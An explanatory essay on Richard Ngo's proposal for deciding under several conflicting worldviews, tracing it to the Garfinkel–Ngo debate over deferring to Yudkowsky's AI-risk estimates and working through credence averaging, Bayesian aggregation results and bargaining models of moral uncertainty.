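# Richard Ngo's "Making decisions using multiple worldviews" and deference in AI alignment

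## What does Ngo propose, and what dispute led to it?

*Making decisions using multiple worldviews* is an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how to act when several worldviews conflict and one cannot merge them. Ngo argues that one should first decide what to do under each worldview separately, then look for a compromise between the resulting plans. A common alternative is to average the worldviews' probabilities and act on the average. He published the essay on 13 July 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It grew out of a dispute on that site over how far people should trust one man's judgement about the dangers of AI.

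In 2022 Ngo worked on the governance team of the AI company OpenAI. He later told Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* that he had been an in-house futurist there. Before joining OpenAI, he was a research engineer at DeepMind and spent a year on a philosophy doctorate at Cambridge. He has now left OpenAI, and the profile *Richard Ngo* on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes him as an independent researcher who studies how smaller agents combine into larger ones.

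Ngo uses *worldview* to mean a set of beliefs, values or heuristics that produces opinions about the world without relying on any other such set. Examples include an ideology, a scientific paradigm, a moral theory and a single person's outlook. A *credence* is the probability someone assigns to a claim.

Suppose a walker looks at the morning sky and puts the chance of rain at 20%. This is her *inside view*, what she concludes from her own understanding before adjusting for what others think. Her neighbour, who has farmed the valley for forty years, says 80%. She cannot follow how he reads the clouds, but he is usually right, so she settles on 60%. This is her *all-things-considered credence*, the probability she holds after adjusting for others' opinions. She practised *deference* by letting another person's judgement shape her belief without checking the reasons for it. She took only one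 number from the farmer and used none of the other opinions in his worldview, such as which paths flood and how long the rain will last.

### The quarrel over Yudkowsky's record

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the worry that misaligned AI, or AI with goals its makers did not intend, could wipe out humanity. In a 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky treated this outcome as almost certain. The essay frightened many readers.

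It also troubled Ben Garfinkel, for a different reason. Howie Lempel, Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris had interviewed him two years earlier for *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). His *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (19 June 2022) argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about the level of AI risk any more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on the subject. Garfinkel put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he called extremely high, and he recommended that people read Yudkowsky's arguments. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky had never asked for deference and had often warned against too much of it. But he worried that newcomers, who know least about the range of opinion in the field, were adopting an extreme estimate from its most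 visible figure, and that others were then adopting it from them. If the estimate was too high, he thought, the community would neglect other risks, frighten its own members and look like a cult to outsiders.

Garfinkel's evidence was a set of Yudkowsky's old predictions. Until at least 1999, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result. As Garfinkel understood it, this belief was a large part of the case for founding the institute. In his account, the institute at first set out to build a superintelligent AI itself because its founders saw no other way to manage the nanotechnology in time. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently thought his small team would build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010".

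A third example came from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would overtake humanity. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement": a few programmers reach some deep insights and write an AI that needs little computing power, and the AI improves its own code until it far surpasses everyone. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and to accumulated content, roughly what researchers now call data. Garfinkel judged that the decade of progress after the debate fitted Hanson's side better. He also found Yudkowsky's reasons too thin for such a dramatic forecast. They included the fact that a human genome fits into less than a gigabyte and the observation that a small difference in brain architecture seems to separate people from chimpanzees. Garfinkel added that Hanson had also erred in the debate by praising CYC, a project far from the methods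 that later succeeded.

Garfinkel himself called these cases "cherry-picked" and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He still thought the selection was fair, because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes. Several commenters disagreed. The one who wrote the longest objection pointed out that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote on nanotechnology, that he had since disavowed his early work, and that he had called the AI date "only a guess" in the passage where he gave it. The commenter compared holding such writing against him to digging up a school essay. The commenter also still expected AI progress to be sudden and local, and so did not consider the Hanson debate a failure.

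The comparison with a school essay seems too kind. Garfinkel answered that few people in their early twenties conclude that a technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. He added that Yudkowsky's old belief, like his current one, was an unusually high credence in near-term doom from a new technology. But the commenters had found a real weakness, since the two clear misses both come from the years around 2000 and the later examples depend on disputes that were still open. Garfinkel's post also ranked Yudkowsky against other informed people without examining anyone else's predictions.

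Garfinkel conceded part of this in a long comment after the discussion. He wrote that one could fairly regard his central thesis as "importantly under-supported" by the arguments in the post. He had given two reasons for giving Yudkowsky extra weight, his early insights and his many years of thought, and one reason against it, a record of overconfidence. He had concluded that these at least cancelled out, but had not shown how to weigh them. He said he should either have defended the overall claim more explicitly or have presented the post as some evidence about how reliable Yudkowsky's estimates are. He also explained that he had read through old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and picked the examples that came to mind first. He stood by the narrower claim that Yudkowsky is biased toward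 dramatic and overconfident predictions, and by the view that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public.

### Two ideas of what deference is for

Ngo was not a follower of Yudkowsky. Daniel Filan (2022) interviewed Ngo that March in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, and one topic was Ngo's earlier series of conversations with Yudkowsky about how hard it is to align AI. Ngo voted down Garfinkel's post, but in his comment under it he agreed that many people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight and that there was a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident.

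He disagreed that a mixed record justifies equal deference. He argued that most people without embarrassing predictions avoided them by never making a large claim, often because they could not have produced the early insights themselves. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He added that hindsight hides how hard the early work was, because people forget how many foolish things they would have said in Yudkowsky's position.

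Ngo also disputed what readers should take from a thinker they trust. There are so many possible ideas about the big questions of the future that he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas and arguments deserve serious attention, and that exact probabilities mattered less. By this measure, he thought people should defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, while correcting for overconfidence. As evidence, he cited the effective altruism community's strong shift toward Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade. That evidence is difficult to use because part of the shift may have come from deference to Yudkowsky, which was what Garfinkel was complaining about.

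In his reply, Garfinkel separated two questions that he thought Ngo had conflated: whether Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker, and whether his credences deserve unusual weight. He did not dispute the first, but he denied that it settles the second. He also thought it was not enough to know that AI risk deserves attention, because the community had already accepted that, and it mattered whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

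Ngo gave more support for this distinction in later reflections. He suggested that the first person to take seriously the theory that covid escaped from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Other things being equal, he would defer somewhat more to pioneers, because they have usually thought about their subject the longest. But a pioneer may be attached to the theory, or may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. People who were dismissive at first and then came round have at least shown that they can change their minds.

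Garfinkel also wanted to ignore a thinker's influence when judging how reliable their beliefs are. He wrote that if Yudkowsky had published nothing and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas in his readers' heads, his beliefs would be exactly as reliable as they are now. One commenter replied that the decision to publish is a sign of good judgement about what is important. This seems right, though someone with good judgement about what is important can still misjudge how probable it is.

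Ngo also worried about how Garfinkel read track records. Some people publicly state their inside view, while others report a figure they have already adjusted toward other people's. The second group will tend to look better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities more closely match how often things turn out true, even if they have contributed no understanding of their own. Readers who defer to this group are then deferring to people who were themselves deferring. In the rain example, a villager who asks the walker hears 60%, and may not realise that this figure mostly reflects the farmer's opinion. Ngo feared that such habits would push people who think originally in public out of the discussion.

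By this point Garfinkel and Ngo agreed on much about Yudkowsky himself, but they had different situations in mind when they discussed deference. Garfinkel pictured someone who has a known question, such as how large the risk is, and needs the best available number. Ngo thought real decisions rarely look like this, because the options and the relevant considerations are themselves unclear. Each picture fits some cases. A funder splitting a budget between AI and pandemics needs some idea of the probabilities, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued to Ngo in the same thread, whereas a student choosing a research topic may get more from a good list of unsolved problems. Ngo had no worked-out theory that covered both cases and said in the thread that he would write one, which appeared twenty-four days after Garfinkel's post.

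### The proposal and its limits

In the essay, Ngo contrasts two procedures for making decisions. Under what he calls the *epistemic approach*, a person estimates each worldview's accuracy from its past performance, uses these estimates to combine the different credences into one all-things-considered credence for each important claim, and makes decisions with the result. Under the *policy approach*, she estimates how useful the advice drawn from each worldview has been. Within each worldview separately, she then works out an overall strategy for how to behave (a *policy*) and notes which decisions matter most from that standpoint. She combines the strategies only afterwards, for example by giving each a share of her money or time. Ngo objects that the epistemic approach merges beliefs too early, before anyone has used them to compare possible courses of action, and so loses the connections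 between answers within the same worldview. He proposes something like a negotiation, in which each worldview has most influence over the decisions that matter most from its standpoint.

The walker from the earlier example would spend a full day on the ridge if she went by her own view of the weather. If she went by the farmer's view, she would be home by noon and keep off the river path. If she averages their forecasts, she gets a 60% chance of rain and still has to decide what to do, without the farmer's knowledge of the river. If she compares plans instead, she may find that starting early on the ridge and returning by the upper road gives her most of what each view recommends.

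Ngo calls the skill involved *meta-rationality*. He uses "intelligence" to mean the basic capacity to build and combine worldviews, and "rationality" to mean choosing well what to apply that capacity to. Meta-rationality is the skill of dealing with several incompatible worldviews when one's ability to combine them is extremely limited, whether by lack of time, lack of information or the limits of one's own mind. He treats it as a limiting case of ordinary rationality, with no sharp boundary between the two. He compares it with emotional life, where the ideal is to have integrated the different parts of oneself, but a person who hasn't yet done so still needs some way for the parts to get along.

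Ngo's proposal is modest, because he still thinks the ideal is a single coherent worldview with clearly marked uncertainties, and that a person should adopt one if she can. If she half remembers a statistic and a friend has just looked it up, she should accept the correction and fit it into what she already believes, with no need for a compromise between policies. This is harder when the disagreement covers many questions at once. A scientist may work in a period of crisis, with contradictory frameworks that are each meant to explain the same phenomenon. Someone may accept an ideology that implies nothing else matters and still find common sense compelling. Or a person may have a strong inside view and also want to give some weight to trusted friends who see the world quite differently. Ngo warns that combining such worldviews claim by claim can produce a "frankenstein worldview" full of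 internal inconsistencies.

Deference about AI risk is often one of these harder cases. A newcomer who takes Yudkowsky's estimate on trust has not followed the reasoning that connects it to his other beliefs, such as which research is worth doing, and so cannot tell which of those beliefs would have to change if the estimate were lower. The newcomer could spend a year studying the arguments and come to understand some of those connections, which would make part of the merging possible. Ngo gives no test for when to stop trying to merge worldviews. His proposal applies to the decisions people have to make in the meantime.

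## Does averaging the beliefs of different worldviews lead to bad decisions?

It can, if a person averages the beliefs one claim at a time. Under the epistemic approach, she takes a weighted average of the worldviews' credences in each claim before she compares any plans. Ngo's essay gives an example of how this can go wrong.

### A college application

Ngo imagines someone deciding whether to apply to MIT. On one worldview, she is very likely to get in and very likely to regret going. On another, she has almost no chance of getting in but would be happy there. Ngo gives no figures, so the ones below are illustrative. They assume the two worldviews have equal weight, applying takes 1 unit of effort, and she attends if MIT admits her.

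| | Chance of admission | Value of attending | Expected value of applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| View A | 90% | −2 | 0.90 × (−2) − 1 = −2.8 |
| View B | 2% | +10 | 0.02 × 10 − 1 = −0.8 |
| Chance and value averaged separately | 46% | +4 | 0.46 × 4 − 1 = +0.84 |

Applying is a mistake on either view, but it looks worthwhile if she averages the opportunity's likelihood and its value separately. She ends up believing in what Ngo calls "a medium-good chance of a medium-good opportunity", which is better than anything either view offers her.

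The same procedure can also make a plan look too bad. In a later exchange with the economist Philip Trammell, Ngo supposed that a person gives her own novel plan a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100. The plan is worth $900 on her view and $10 on the experts' view, so the average is $455. If she averages the chances (50%) and the payoffs ($550) separately and then multiplies the results, she gets only $275.

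One identity explains both results:

mean of (chance × value) = mean chance × mean value + covariance of chance and value

The covariance is positive when the views with the higher chances also have the higher values, and negative when they have the lower values. It is the average, across the views, of each view's difference from the average chance times its difference from the average value. View A is 0.44 above the average chance of admission and 6 below the average value, and view B is 0.44 below and 6 above, so the covariance is −2.64. Adding this to 0.46 × 4 gives −0.8, and subtracting the cost of applying gives −1.8, halfway between the two views' results. In the business plan, the covariance is 0.4 × $450, or $180, which is the gap between $275 and $455.

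The covariance is zero when all the views agree on the chance or all agree on the value. So for Garfinkel's question about the size of AI risk, averaging the probabilities of extinction gives the right expected loss if everyone agrees how bad extinction would be. But a funder also needs to know how much of the risk a grant would remove, and estimates of that may be correlated with estimates of the risk. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 95% and thinks the grant would remove a thousandth of it, while an optimist puts it at 5% and thinks the grant would remove a fiftieth. Each expects the grant to cut the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Averaging the two risks and the two fractions separately, then multiplying the averages, gives about 0.5 points, which is five times too much.

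### Keeping each view's beliefs together

The mistake is multiplying the average chance of admission by the average value of attending, and a person can average beliefs without doing this. Suppose the applicant thinks each view has an even chance of being right. Her chance of admission is indeed 46%, but 45 of those 46 percentage points come from view A, so a letter of admission would be strong evidence that view A is right and that she will regret going. Given admission, the expected value of attending is about −1.74, not +4. Multiplying −1.74 by 46% and subtracting the cost gives −1.8, the correct average.

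Trammell made this point to Ngo with a different example. Something is sticking out of the ground, and it may be a box of treasure or a huge boulder. The box would be easier to dig up, and only the box would be worth digging up. The value of digging is therefore the probability of treasure, times the probability of success given treasure, times the value of the treasure. Every probability in that calculation is all-things-considered, and the result is still correct. The same method works for the business plan. The chance of success is 50%, but success would suggest that the person's own view was right, so the expected payoff given success is $910. Multiplying the two gives $455.

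Ngo anticipated this reply in his essay. He accepted that someone could combine only the final expected values, but thought that most people who use the epistemic approach do it the naive way. He cited Garfinkel, who wanted to use deference to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe, and Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017), which recommends deferring on almost every belief. Neither example shows anyone averaging related beliefs separately and then multiplying the averages, so the evidence that the error is common seems weak. The error is still easy to make, because people tend to share a single probability without the beliefs that go with it.

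Sometimes, though, +0.84 is the right answer. Suppose view A comes from a teacher and view B from a sister, and being right about admissions has nothing to do with being right about happiness. Then four combinations are equally likely. If the teacher is right about the chance and the sister about the value, applying is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = +8. If the sister is right about the chance and the teacher about the value, it is worth −1.04. Averaging these with the original −2.8 and −0.8 gives +0.84. Averaging the chances and the values separately therefore amounts to assuming that a source's opinions are right or wrong independently of each other. That may be quite reasonable for an individual's scattered opinions, but it is a poor assumption for an ideology or a scientific paradigm, where one idea supports many conclusions.

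### When values differ as well

So far the two views have disagreed only about facts, because their scores measure how well the applicant's life goes in the same way. The problem is harder if the scores reflect different values, for example if view B's +10 reflects a love of prestige and view A's −2 reflects a love of quiet. Economists have studied this problem for groups whose members differ in both their probabilities and their *utilities*, the numbers representing how much each person wants each outcome.

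In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that form a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that a procedure can meet these conditions only if the group always takes its probabilities from the same member. Replacing the simple average with another formula for combining beliefs therefore cannot solve the problem in general.

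Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995) examines when a group's preferences can both fit a single set of probabilities and utilities and respect the *Pareto principle*, which says that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. Under a weak version of the principle and some technical restrictions, only dictatorial rules work. Under a strong version, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, no rule works. In a later summary, Mongin noted that other solutions appear when the technical restrictions are relaxed, and that there is an exception for groups whose members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. The covariance vanishes in much the same circumstances as this exception.

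These theorems are also a problem for averaging expected utilities. A group that adds up its members' expected utilities will respect their unanimous preferences, but its choices will not in general fit any single set of beliefs and values. Mongin reported that some writers resolved this conflict by giving up the Pareto principle, and others by giving up the requirement that the group reason like a single Bayesian, who acts on one set of probabilities and revises it as evidence comes in. Ngo's proposal also gives up this requirement, at least for worldviews that a person has not managed to merge.

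Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, kept the Bayesian requirement, including proper updating on new evidence, and otherwise required only minimal respect for unanimity. He showed that the only continuous rules that meet these conditions average values arithmetically and credences *geometrically*, by multiplying them and taking a root. In the college case, view A's odds of admission are 9 to 1 and view B's are 1 to 49, so their geometric average with equal weights is 3 to 7, or 30%. Applying is then worth 0.3 × 4 − 1 = +0.2, so even this rule recommends applying, which both views reject.

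Whether that is a defect depends on how much unanimous advice should count. Ngo writes that any reasonable combined policy would follow the two views' shared advice not to put much effort into applying. Mongin (2015) gives a reason to doubt this. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, he argued that agreement on a preference has no force of its own when people reach it for conflicting reasons. He assumed that everyone involved was reflective and could state their reasons. In the college case, a supporter of view A would not apply because she expects regret, while a supporter of view B would not apply because she expects rejection. Each thinks the other has reached the right answer from a false prediction.

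Mongin's argument matters most when the applicant has some reason to trust the teacher on admissions and the sister on happiness. Then she should combine the teacher's view on admissions with the sister's view on happiness, and may well end up applying. If she cannot judge their reasons at all, she has little reason to reject their shared advice not to apply.

Some economists have responded by requiring a group to respect unanimous preferences only where its members also agree on the relevant probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) describes a remaining problem, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call "complementary ignorance". People may agree on a probability only because each has different private information. For example, two doctors who have each seen a different half of the test results might both put a diagnosis at 20%, when the full set would make it nearly certain.

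### Averaging expected values

If separate averaging is unreliable, an alternative is to calculate each option's expected value under each worldview, then average those values across worldviews. Ngo thinks this is rarely workable, for several reasons.

One problem with averaging is that worldviews may lack a common unit. For example, the best way to influence the future is changing culture on one worldview and technical research on another. Someone who wants to average the two worldviews' estimates must first decide how much cultural change is worth one research result, and there may be no way to decide this from within either worldview.

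Even with a common unit, a worldview with extreme stakes can outweigh all the others. Ngo's example is *Pascal's mugging*, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems worth the loss. Suppose a person gives 1% weight to a worldview on which some action is worth a million units, and 99% to worldviews on which it does 100 units of harm. The average is 10,000 − 99, so the improbable worldview decides this choice, and it would decide most others too. But large stakes sometimes should dominate, as many people who worry about extinction would say, so this objection needs a way to tell which extreme claims to ignore, and Ngo does not give one.

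Differences in values also raise a problem of scale. A worldview's recommendations don't determine the scale of its utilities. Multiplying them all by 1,000 changes none of the recommendations but gives the worldview 1,000 times the influence on a sum. When worldviews recommend different things, the choice of scale can therefore determine the outcome. It doesn't in the college case, because both worldviews value applying less than staying put, and no positive rescaling can change that.

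A proposed remedy is *variance normalisation*, which rescales each worldview's utilities to have the same average and spread across the available options. Ngo objects that the result depends on how one divides up the options. For instance, a weekend trip to Paris could be one plan or several more detailed ones. In an invented example, the options are to go to Paris, stay at home or work at the office. Paris is worth 1 on the first worldview, home is worth 1 on the second, and everything else is worth 0. After normalisation, Paris leads home by 2.12 on the first worldview and home leads Paris by 2.12 on the second, so the two options tie. If "Paris by plane" and "Paris by train" are listed separately, with the same values as before, the lead for Paris falls to 2.00 and the lead for home rises to 2.31. The person now stays at home, only because Paris was listed as two options. Ngo adds that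 it is unclear which range of possible situations one should normalise over. He would rather have worldviews bargain over actions, which avoids putting their utilities on one scale.

Most of these difficulties come from differences in values. When two people want the same thing but disagree about the facts, as in the $455 example, their expected values are in the same unit, so averaging them works.

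### Lewis's case for modesty

The best argument for averaging beliefs is that it makes them more accurate. Lewis defends a strong form of *epistemic modesty*, the position that your own opinion deserves no more weight than the opinion of anyone else who is equally reliable. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence, but Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider, Oliver, who knows only this, should say 60%, because he has no reason to favour either of them. Over thousands of such disagreements, he would do better this way than by siding with one person. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so he should also say 60%. He may object that he has looked at the leaves himself, but his 80% already takes the leaves into account, so giving his own opinion extra weight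 for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

If people's errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth, the typical error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, to about a third of one person's error with ten people and a tenth with a hundred. When others know more, Lewis recommends moving past the midpoint towards their view. For example, averaging a sundial's reading with an atomic clock's is no better than using the atomic clock alone. He also argues that showing economists are biased is not enough to justify trusting an amateur over them, because the amateur may have the same biases and know less economics.

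Lewis still wants people to think for themselves, and he recommends tracking one's inside view alongside one's all-things-considered credence. A researcher can then pursue an unpopular theory even if she thinks it is probably wrong, because her field is more likely to find the truth if some people explore such theories. He acknowledges that the right experts can be hard to identify. For example, in the early 1940s, specialists in explosives might have dismissed the idea of a vastly more powerful bomb, while the physicists building one knew better.

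The college example barely weakens Lewis's argument, which is about the accuracy of each credence. For someone who trusted both views equally, 46% was the right credence, and a modest person only has to avoid multiplying it by the wrong number.

Ngo also objects that modesty gives a person's own opinion almost no role. Suppose she is 90% confident in a project and 99 equally reliable people are 10% confident. The average is 10.8%, so her opinion raises it by less than one percentage point. Ngo concludes that a consistent believer in modesty would basically never make important decisions based on her own opinions. Lewis accepts that one's own view should count for very little, but Ngo thinks most people will find this hard to believe.

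In his blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017), published days after Lewis's, Ngo himself found it hard to avoid the conclusion that two equally good reasoners who are 80% and 20% confident in a claim should both move to 50%. But if one such person can change his view that much, he wrote, the opinions of billions should make it impossible for any rational person to defy a consensus. He also saw a regress, in which a careful person becomes a little less confident in the results of any method of reasoning because the method might be flawed. The corrected method might be flawed too, and if she keeps correcting she ends up believing very little. Ngo considered several ways to avoid these problems but did not settle on one.

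In the later exchange, Ngo argued that defying a consensus makes a person more likely to be wrong but also more valuable if she is right, and that the two effects are often about the same size. Trammell replied that unlikely ideas can be worth acting on, but that this doesn't justify misjudging their probabilities. A startup founder may benefit from overconfidence, but it is still overconfidence. In the project above, for example, if the cost is $50 and everyone agrees that success would pay $1,000, a 10.8% chance of success gives an expected payoff of $108, so she should go ahead while expecting to fail. Another commenter questioned whether the two effects usually balance. A pilot who tries a landing method that 99% of pilots reject gains little if she is right and may crash if she is wrong.

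Ngo held that the right kind of probability depends on its use, and rejected the view that all-things-considered probabilities are correct and inside-view ones mistaken. He compared deferential credences to the averaged beliefs of a group, which he thought were a poor basis for group decisions unless something like a prediction market produced them. Trammell did not pursue this in the thread. He had the better case on the arithmetic, since his method reaches $455 without giving up all-things-considered probabilities, but he had no complete theory of modesty either. In the post that began the exchange, he wrote that formalising modesty was basically an unsolved problem, and that telling people to split the difference does not help much when everyone involved thinks they already have.

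## How would worldviews bargain over a decision, and would it work?

Under Ngo's policy approach, a person weights each worldview by how useful its advice has been, and works out each worldview's plan separately before combining them. Setting the weights is a separate hard problem, so this section assumes for now that she has settled them.

Ngo imagines a parliament combining the worldviews' plans. Each worldview has a delegate, whose votes are proportional to the worldview's weight. The delegates spread their votes over the possible policies, and each policy's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

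The parliament comes from work on moral uncertainty, which asks how to act without knowing which moral theory is right. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, described a model he was developing with the philosopher Toby Ord. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Suppose someone assigns a 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. Bostrom thought she would live mostly for herself but give part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would trade away nearly everything else for that.

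A party with 90% of the delegates would normally have no reason to trade. Bostrom therefore had the delegates believe that an action's chance of winning is proportional to its votes, while the parliament in fact always takes the action with the most votes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the rule the delegates believe in "proportional chances voting". They keep the deception, which would soon fail in a real parliament but is harmless when the delegates are imaginary. Ngo's short description omits the deception, so in his version a lottery could actually decide which action is taken.

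### Trading one decision for another

Suppose, for illustration, that a person gives worldview A a weight of 0.6 and worldview B a weight of 0.4, and faces two decisions, X and Y.

| | Weight | Value of controlling X | Value of controlling Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldview A | 0.6 | 9 | 1 |
| Worldview B | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |

If a weighted lottery settles each decision separately, A's delegate expects 0.6 × (9 + 1) = 6 and B's expects 0.4 × (2 + 8) = 4. If they instead agree that A decides X and B decides Y, A gets 9 and B gets 8. Under majority rule, A would win both decisions and get 10, and B would have nothing to offer in exchange for Y.

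The table gives each worldview ten points to spread over the two decisions, which already puts them on a common scale by assuming that X and Y together matter as much under A as under B. Suppose B instead had 100 points and valued the decisions at 20 and 80. The trade would still benefit both sides, since B would get 80 rather than the 40 it would get from the lottery. But a rule that gave each decision to the highest bidder would now give both to B. So delegates can recognise a good trade without a common scale, as Ngo hoped, but they need a further rule to choose among several trades that would benefit everyone.

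They also need to bargain over both decisions at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, give a case with the same structure. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She is equally divided between a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters far more, and a common-sense theory, on which the killing matters far more. If she treats the choices separately, she tosses a coin for each under their bargaining model, which has an average value of 0 according to both theories. If she treats them as one choice, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which has a value of 9 according to both.

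The obvious remedy is to bundle decisions together, but it is hard to know how many to include. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament that settled a whole lifetime of choices at once would miss no trades, but nobody could work out what it would decide. They recommend using common sense to choose which decisions to bring to it. A later proposal is to bundle whatever plans the person can decide on now, which gives Jenny the better result. That still leaves out trades over long periods. If a person lets worldview A choose her career this year in return for letting B make some choice a decade later, she has to remember the bargain and keep it.

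### What happens if the talks fail

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among agreements without putting both sides' values on a common scale. It starts from the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if the talks fail. An agreement's score is the product of the two sides' gains over that point, and the agreement with the highest score wins. If the weighted lottery is the disagreement point, the trade between A and B scores (9 − 6) × (8 − 4) = 12. Giving A a one-in-four chance of controlling Y as well would score 3.25 × 2 = 6.5. Multiplying all of B's values by ten would multiply every score by ten, so the same agreement would win.

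Greaves and Cotton-Barratt applied a version of this rule to moral theories, raising each gain to the power of the theory's credence so that likelier theories count for more. This version also selects the trade between A and B. They had difficulty setting the disagreement point, because there is no fact about what would happen if two moral theories failed to agree, whereas real negotiators can find out what will happen if they walk away. They considered giving each theory the worst available outcome by its own standards, letting a randomly drawn theory decide, and having the person do nothing. They found no compelling reason to prefer one of these, and the choice can matter a great deal. With some disagreement points, even a theory with 1% credence determines the decision, because failure to agree would be disastrous by the other theory's standards and almost no loss by its own.

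Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, offer a more natural starting point for bargaining. Each moral theory gets a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in it, and if bargaining fails, its representative spends that share as the theory recommends. In one of their examples, Jane is giving away her savings and is equally divided between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. Utilitarianism favors funding a fertility charity and anti-natalism favors funding contraception, so if she splits the money, the two gifts cancel out. Bed nets against malaria have some value under both theories.

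Kaczmarek and colleagues write *f*, *c* and *m* for the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, and score the result like this:

utilitarian score = 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m*
anti-natalist score = −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m*

The disagreement point is an even split between fertility and contraception, which scores 0 on both theories. Putting everything into nets scores 3 on both, and Nash's rule selects it. Adding the scores gives the same answer here, but only because of the scale. If we multiply the anti-natalist score by ten, the sum becomes −90*f* + 90*c* + 33*m*, and all the money goes to contraception. Nash's rule still selects the nets. It also stops the worldview in Pascal's mugging from controlling the decision just because the promised reward is larger.

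### Splitting a budget

Ngo's example of a compromise is splitting a budget. If two policies disagree about how to spend money, a person can divide it between them and spend each share on that policy's top priorities. Ngo argues that half the money usually buys much more than half the value, because the best purchases come first. If value grows with the square root of spending, half the budget buys about 71% of the value that the whole budget would.

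Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, already does something similar, called "worldview diversification". As Kaczmarek and colleagues describe it, the organisation divides its credence among worldviews that combine moral and factual positions, and allocates some of its money to each. They call the organisation's stated rationale somewhat imprecise, and offer their theory partly as a justification for the practice. Jane's case shows why fixed shares are not enough, because without a way to make a deal, her two representatives would spend everything and achieve nothing.

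Averaging can also lead to a split. If returns follow a square root, both worldviews measure value on the same scale, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the average is highest when 69% of the money goes to the first worldview and 31% to the second. The two methods differ most when each extra dollar does as much good as the last. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. Under averaging, she gives all the money to deworming, whereas under the ownership model she gives 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens.

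Many people find the split more attractive. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt noticed that when returns are constant, Nash's rule ranks a 60 to 40 split equally with tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum. People who want to split their donations would rarely be just as happy with the coin. They may be assuming that returns diminish, in which case averaging can justify their choice too. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the best version of averaging in their 2019 draft. In the version published in 2023, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they called bargaining neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior.

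### Choices with no middle

One of several objections Ngo raises to his own proposal is that some choices allow no compromise. If one worldview favors going left, another favors going right, and the choice is very important under both, any action will look terrible under one of them. Ngo replies that this happens mostly in toy examples, because real situations offer many strategies, and one of them will usually come close to what each worldview recommends on the issues most important to it. He admits that he has no formal procedure for finding such a strategy and relies on people's intuitive sense of a fair compromise.

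A good compromise may be very different from a midpoint between the two sides' preferred options. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in another. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest. Partly blocking both kills everything, and blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. A person is equally divided between a theory that counts all the animals equally and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Tossing a coin to choose which shaft to block has an expected value of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Leaving both open is worth 18 and 9, so representatives of both theories would agree to it. (The paper's table has 16 and 8, which do not match its description of the case, but the conclusion is the same.) Partly blocking both shafts, which is the midpoint, is the worst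 option on both theories.

Some choices have only two options. In another of their cases, a woman can save two strangers by pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley. She has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. The representatives have nothing to trade, so the lottery leaves a 10% chance that she kills him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to let the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, then take the action most likely to win, much as Bostrom suggested. She then leaves the man alone, and the 10% theory has no effect on her choice.

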